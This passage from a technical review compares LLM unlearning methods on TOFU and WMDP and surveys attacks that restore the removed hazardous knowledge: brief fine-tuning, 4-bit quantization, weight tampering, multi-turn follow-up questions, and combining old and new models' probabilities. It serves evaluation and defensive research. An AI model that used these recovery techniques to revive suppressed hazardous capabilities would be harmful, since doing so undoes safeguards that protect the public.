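All the GA-based objectives above lower the probability of particular strings. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at where that probability goes. One TOFU question asks what language an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, usually writes in. NPO cut the probability score of the stored answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the reply's word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20. The model still replied, "She mainly writes in English," which is a clear case of spurious unlearning.

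This happens because a model's probabilities for the next token must sum to one, so other tokens gain the probability that the target loses. A gradient ascent (GA) step raises the raw score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the target word has probability 0.6 and a synonym has 0.3. The synonym's score rises by 0.3 times the step size, far more than any unrelated word's. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect.

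They tested this by sampling answers from the original model and grouping them by likelihood. A language model judged the most likely group to be closest in meaning to the original answers. During training, both GA and NPO at first raised the probability of this group. GA later collapsed it along with the probability of everything else, while NPO kept it high. NPO's final answers were also much closer in meaning to the originals than those of a model retrained without the data, so the Hsiao Yun-Hwa case was not an isolated one.

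Their remedy also unlearns the model's own confident predictions, its "beliefs". The token version, BS-T, spreads the unlearning signal over the target word and the model's current top $k$ candidates. With half the signal on those candidates and $k=2$, the synonym's score in the example would rise by 0.13 times the step size instead of 0.3. A single step therefore weakens the squeeze without reversing it, but Li and colleagues saw the likely alternatives decline steadily over whole training runs. The sequence version, BS-S, has the model answer the forget set's questions in full and adds those answers to the set.

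Their WMDP results for Zephyr-7B, with a retain term for every method, are as follows.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 45% | 58% |
| NPO | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| WGA | 27% | 30% | 48% |
| RMU | 29% | 27% | 55% |
| BS-T | 26% | 28% | 52% |
| BS-S | 26% | 27% | 54% |

BS-S improves greatly on NPO and roughly ties with RMU. However, the table reports multiple-choice accuracy, which can't detect paraphrase, and the direct evidence for the squeezing effect comes from TOFU. Broad subjects pose a further risk, because if the forget text is a virology paper, some of the model's confident continuations will be ordinary biology, and BS-S would suppress those too. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, May 2026), a preprint with Wang as third author, raises the general problem that someone has to decide how far the set of forbidden answers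 extends, and a poor choice damages both removal and retention.

### Why the rankings disagree

In the objectives paper's TOFU tests, WGA preserved far more of the model's other knowledge than RMU did, but on WMDP it left the model's MMLU score seven points lower than RMU did. Part of this reversal is probably due to the difference between invented authors and real hazards. The forget sets also differ in coverage. TOFU's contains every fact to remove, so lowering the probability of its exact tokens is enough. WMDP includes questions that its forget texts never answer, which favours a method like RMU, whose disruption can spread to those questions.

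The two benchmarks also measure retention differently. ES on other data measures only whether the model reproduces exact wording, which scrambled activations easily disrupt. TOFU has a broader utility score, and at 10% forgetting RMU kept 93% of the original value while WGA kept 98%. Most of WGA's large lead in the table above therefore depends on using ES to measure retention.

But the rankings also change from paper to paper on the same benchmark. In Li and colleagues' own TOFU experiments, which used Llama 3 models and a combined score for removal and utility, RMU beat or tied WGA in eight of nine settings. On WMDP, Yang and colleagues report MMLU scores of 51.0% for WGD, which appears to be WGA with a retain loss, and 49.4% for RMU. Four papers report MMLU scores of 57%, 55%, 49% and 41% for RMU on Zephyr-7B. That spread is wider than most gaps between methods, so tuning matters at least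 as much as the choice of objective.

A developer removing hazardous knowledge can use TOFU to see how an objective fails, as with GA's collapse and NPO's paraphrases, but it is a poor basis for choosing the best one. RMU and BS-S are the sensible starting points on the WMDP evidence. The developer would have to tune both on the actual model, with ordinary biology in the retain set.

### Deleting knowledge or refusing to use it

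GA and its relatives specify what the model should stop producing and leave open what it should produce instead, which is often gibberish. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, supply the missing target. They give each item in the forget set to a DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out why the request falls within the forbidden topic and then a polite refusal. The model being unlearned trains to reproduce both. The full objective of this method, targeted reasoning unlearning, is

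$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}$$

where the first term teaches the reasoning and refusal, and the second combines GA on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They set $\alpha=0.1$.

One of Liao and colleagues' motivating cases is a WMDP biology question about how type VI secretion systems, which bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells, differ from similar systems. When asked in English, a model unlearned with NPO produced a string of repeated characters. When asked in Spanish, it produced fluent text, and they conclude that it revealed the same knowledge. But the answer they print is an English story about a woman's tumour surgery that doesn't mention secretion systems. The case shows that NPO's suppression depended on the language of the question, but not that the knowledge survived.

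Liao and colleagues use a DeepSeek model to rate answers on WMDP from 0 to 10. The table averages their three ratings for unlearning quality and their three for retention quality on the biology task.

| Model | Unlearning quality | Retention quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 4.21 |
| RMU | 1.93 | 6.48 |
| Targeted reasoning unlearning | 7.01 | 4.19 |
| The same, without the reasoning | 8.99 | 2.87 |
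| The same, without the refusal target | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These ratings can't replace WMDP accuracy. Unlearning quality rewards relevant, helpful refusals, so a model that has lost all its knowledge and produces gibberish scores zero, while one trained on bare refusals scores highest. The retention ratings are also odd, since RMU scores well above the model it started from. The same DeepSeek model wrote the refusals and graded them, which may favour the method. The table does support the claim that the reasoning helps the model refuse more selectively, because leaving it out raised refusals and lowered retention.

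Training a model to recognise and refuse a topic probably deletes very little by itself. Wang and colleagues tested preference optimization (PO), which trains the model to give a replacement answer such as "I don't know". With Llama-2-7B and 10% of TOFU to forget, ES on the forget set was 0.83 before PO and 0.84 afterwards. Given the opening of the old answer, the model could still complete it as well as before. Liao and colleagues accept that new response patterns don't fully remove knowledge, so they include the GA term. But they give it a small weight, and they note that the refusal term's gradients can offset those of GA. A model can recognise a dangerous question without knowing the answer, so refusal and deletion are compatible, but Liao and colleagues' ratings don't show how much knowledge was deleted.

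*Distinguishable Deletion* tries to get both and keeps them separate. Yang and colleagues use a quantity called free energy, computed from the model's raw scores $z_v$ for every possible next token $v$:

$$E=-T\log\sum_v e^{z_v/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature setting. They take low energy to mean that the model has a confident answer and high energy to mean that it has none. Training raises the energy above one boundary on the forget set and keeps it below another on the retain set. Both boundaries come from the original model's scores. When the model is in use, a separate check measures the energy of each response and replaces the response with a refusal if the energy is too high.

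Energy is an imperfect sign of knowledge. Subtracting 5 from every raw score raises the energy by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training could meet the energy target without removing any knowledge. The WMDP results suggest that training did more than shift the scores uniformly, since that would not have changed the model's choices. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 25.7% on biology and from 39.2% to 27.4% on cybersecurity, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 52.6%. The refusal check replaces gibberish with a clear answer, but like any filter it offers no protection once the weights are public.

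## How to test whether the knowledge comes back

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone or only hidden. To find out which, researchers try to bring it back, most often by relearning, which means training the model further. A good recovery test has to rule out the possibility that this extra training taught the model the answers. If someone retrains an unlearned model on virology papers and its virology score rises, the papers may have taught it the subject again.

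### Separating hidden knowledge from new knowledge

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another. One set consists of the years in which various events happened. Knowing the date of one event gives almost no help in guessing the date of an unrelated one, so if retraining on the first date brings back the second, the second was still in the weights.

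The retrained models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on facts from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. A model that once scored 60% would return to about 53%, where guessing gives 25%. Deeb and Roger also found signs that removal looks more robust for facts learned in later fine-tuning. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors through such fine-tuning, so a method that survives relearning on TOFU may still fail on virology.

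In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took models unlearned with RMU and fine-tuned them on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects. The models regained most of the hazardous abilities. The ten examples could not have taught them virology, so RMU must have left the knowledge in place. Removing particular directions from the activations had a similar effect.

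Even rounding the weights can bring text back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stored unlearned models at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory. Among methods that include a term to protect general ability, the share of "forgotten" knowledge still present rose from an average of 21% to 83%. They argue that these methods change the weights so little that rounding often gives them the same values as the original model's weights would have after rounding.

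These findings were mostly about particular methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using five attacks that change only the model's input and six that tamper with the model itself. Fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods of the time within 16 steps. The tampering attacks also predicted how well unseen input attacks would work, though they tended to overestimate their success. Tampering is therefore a useful test even for a developer who never releases the weights, because it gives a cautious estimate of what an untried prompt might extract.

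### How much knowledge returns

The widest recent test is part of TRIAGE, the framework that classifies unlearned models by their internal changes. In September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou reported applying 11 unlearning methods to four base models, then giving each of the 44 resulting models the same short training on 50 documents from WMDP's forget set. The table shows scores before and after relearning for four of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column covers the MMLU subjects that aren't close to the hazardous topics.

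| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| GA | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| ATU | 69.8% → 70.5% | 44.1% → 44.0% | 65.7% → 66.5% |

The original model scored 69.8% on biology and 44.2% on cybersecurity, so RMU's effect disappeared almost completely. On Zephyr-7B, the average of the two scores also rose 27.8 points, from near chance to within half a point of the original.

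This design separates recovered knowledge from new learning less well than Deeb and Roger's. The training documents come from the forget set, and WMDP's biology texts are the papers behind its questions, so some of the gain could be new learning. The ATU row serves as a control. ATU had barely changed its model, which still got 30% of the biology questions and 56% of the cybersecurity questions wrong, so it had room to improve. If the 50 documents taught the answers, this model should have improved too, but it hardly did. Most of the knowledge RMU's model regained had therefore probably never been removed.

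Of the 44 models, 16 regained more than five points. Many of the others had nothing to regain, since only 25 models had lost more than five points. Of those 25, 17 regained over half of their loss, including one that gained just under five points. The other eight had MMLU scores between 24% and 39%, well below their base models. One of them, GA on Llama-3.1-8B, resisted relearning because GA had severely damaged the model. None of the 44 models lost substantial hazardous knowledge, kept its general ability and then resisted relearning.

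Ataee and Triantafillou also found that a larger internal shift on the forget set was associated with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65 across 11 Llama-3.1-8B models). Part of this is trivial, since there was nothing to recover when a method had changed nothing. The results also provide little evidence about larger models, because ten of the 11 methods had no real effect on Qwen3-32B's WMDP scores. Its low recovery therefore isn't a sign of robustness. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single, modest attack and expect a stronger one to recover more.

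### What a user can recover by asking

Retraining requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Someone using a chatbot can only send it text, and may find the removed knowledge harder to recover. Pan and Wang tested this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (March 2026), using ordinary follow-up questions about WMDP's biology set.

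In one test they asked the model to reconsider its answer, without saying whether it was right. In another they told the model when its answer was wrong and prevented it from choosing that option again. This feedback gives away information, because random guessing with a second try among the other three options is right half the time. The fair comparison is accuracy on the questions the model first got wrong, where guessing gives 33%. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, with NPO including ordinary training on a retain set.

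| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Second try at missed questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% | 57.4% |
| GA | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% | 24.8% |
| NPO | 25.4% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 30.0% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 55.2% |

The NPO model's score doubled after a request to think again, which can't have taught it any biology. The GA and NPO models also beat the original model on second tries, though only because the questions they had missed included many easy ones. Both clearly still had much of the knowledge. But their MMLU scores were close to chance, so they were too broken for any developer to release, and some of the recovery may have come from the follow-up request getting them to answer multiple-choice questions properly again.

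RMU's result matters more because its model was still usable. Its second tries were only slightly better than guessing, with 34.9% correct on Zephyr-7B. Follow-up questions recovered almost none of the removed knowledge, but brief retraining brought back nearly all of it in Ataee and Triantafillou's tests. This is the clearest evidence that the same unlearned model can be fairly safe when people can only query it and unsafe once its weights are public.

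This is still only evidence about users who aren't trying to get around the unlearning. Pan and Wang used two models and multiple-choice questions, and Łucki and colleagues found that jailbreaks that had seemed ineffective against unlearning could work when adapted to it. RMU's stability also seems partly due to a tendency to keep the same answer, right or wrong. When Pan and Wang told the Llama model that its answer was wrong and left every option available, it changed the answer only 18% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the original model.

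The same experiments showed that RMU can also give harmless users worse answers. After a conversation containing WMDP biology questions, the RMU model's MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0%, and on Zephyr-7B it fell from 54.3% to about 25%. An earlier conversation about sociology did not cause such a drop. The scrambled activations from the biology text probably remain in the model's context and disrupt later answers. A student who asks about a virus and then about contract law could get poor answers to both. A standard MMLU test would miss this problem because each question starts a fresh conversation.

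### When someone also has the old model

Exact unlearning retrains a model without the unwanted data, so the new model has no trace of that data for relearning to bring back. But the new model can still leak the data to someone who has kept the old one. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the two models together reveal more of the removed text than the old model does alone.

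The attack selects words that became less likely after the removal. Suppose the old model gives two candidates for the next word probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and the new model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The attack selects the second word, although the old model alone would select the first, because only the second word's probability fell, which suggests that it came from the removed text. A filter rejects words to which the old model gave a very low probability, because otherwise the output tends to turn into nonsense.

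Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the first half of each removed text and counted how often the attack reproduced the second half exactly. On WMDP's texts, the results were:

| Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

This is a serious problem for privacy, where the exact text is the secret. A patient who asks a hospital to remove a record could make that record easier to extract. It matters less for weapons knowledge, because anyone with the old weights can already ask the old model for help, and WMDP's biology texts are published papers that an attacker can read without a model. The finding matters most when the removed documents were never public. The finding also applies to interfaces that show word probabilities, since an attacker could save the old model's probabilities before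 the developer replaces that model.

The developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so unlearning protects only the versions released after the unlearning is done.

### Claims of resistance that lack a test

In the paper that proposed unlearning a model's own confident answers, Li and colleagues state that unlearning is less vulnerable to jailbreaks and retraining than harmful-content detectors or defences placed in the prompt. Unlearning has an advantage over a detector when the weights are public, but the evidence above suggests that it is easy to reverse.

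Li and colleagues support the claim by citing *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch and colleagues, 2024), but that paper largely contradicts the claim. Lynch and colleagues examined a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter and could reliably extract more knowledge from it than the usual test showed. Pan and Wang cite the same paper as evidence that a small amount of data can restore unlearned knowledge.

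Li and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the knowledge comes back, because none of them is a jailbreak or relearning attack. They measure removal and retention on three benchmarks, use a language model to judge whether answers keep the original meaning, and compare settings and training times. Their method suppresses paraphrases better than NPO, which should help against a user who rewords a question. But a model can stop giving any likely version of an answer and still have the knowledge in its weights, so resistance to paraphrase is no evidence of resistance to retraining. The method still needs Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on one set of facts and tests it on a separate set.

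That test is at least as important for Liao and colleagues' reasoned refusals, because further training can weaken a model's habit of refusing without teaching it any hazardous facts. A jailbreak test would also show whether the model still recognises disguised requests.

### Making the removal last

One response is to prepare the model for relearning while it unlearns. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, start from the fact that brief retraining moves the weights only a short distance. They therefore train for good removal at the worst point nearby as well as at the final weights:

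$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_u(\theta+\delta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the unlearning objective, $\delta$ is a small change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. A separate term helps the model retain its other knowledge. This approach, called sharpness-aware minimisation, made unlearning more resistant to relearning on WMDP and also helped against jailbreaks. But the objective covers only weight changes up to size $\rho$, and an attacker who has the weights can keep training until they have changed by more than $\rho$.

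In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Changsheng Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address the risk that a customer might accidentally revive hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning an unlearned model for mathematics or sentiment analysis. Their method adds a penalty that makes the model less likely to drift out of its unlearned state during such training. Preparing the model with one fine-tuning dataset also protected it during fine-tuning on other tasks. The method suits a company that offers fine-tuning and can inspect the data customers upload. It protects less well against someone who deliberately tries to restore the knowledge and can choose any data.

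Another approach is to copy the unlearned model's behaviour into different weights. If unlearning hides knowledge without deleting it, a new model trained only on the unlearned model's outputs should pick up its visible abilities but not the hidden knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They partly corrupted a copy of the unlearned model with random noise, then trained the copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. Adding more noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but repairing the copy then takes more compute.

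On small language and arithmetic tasks, the resulting model was as robust as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method took 60% to 80% as much computing power as training from scratch and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It also improved robustness on WMDP. Of the repairs to an existing model, there is the most reason to expect this one to work against someone who has the weights, because it is designed to destroy what relearning would revive. But 60% of the computing power needed to train a large model is still an enormous amount, and using that much gives up much of unlearning's advantage over retraining.

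A developer who can plan ahead may do better to leave hazardous text out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. That was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. It was also far more than the 16 steps in Che and colleagues' study, although the two groups used different models and attacks.

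Filtering training data can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. A filtered model also can't easily serve both the public and approved virologists, who would need a second model trained with the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information in its prompt, for example from a search tool. A company that hosts the model can restrict its tools and screen the documents that reach it, but someone who runs the weights privately can supply any document they can find.
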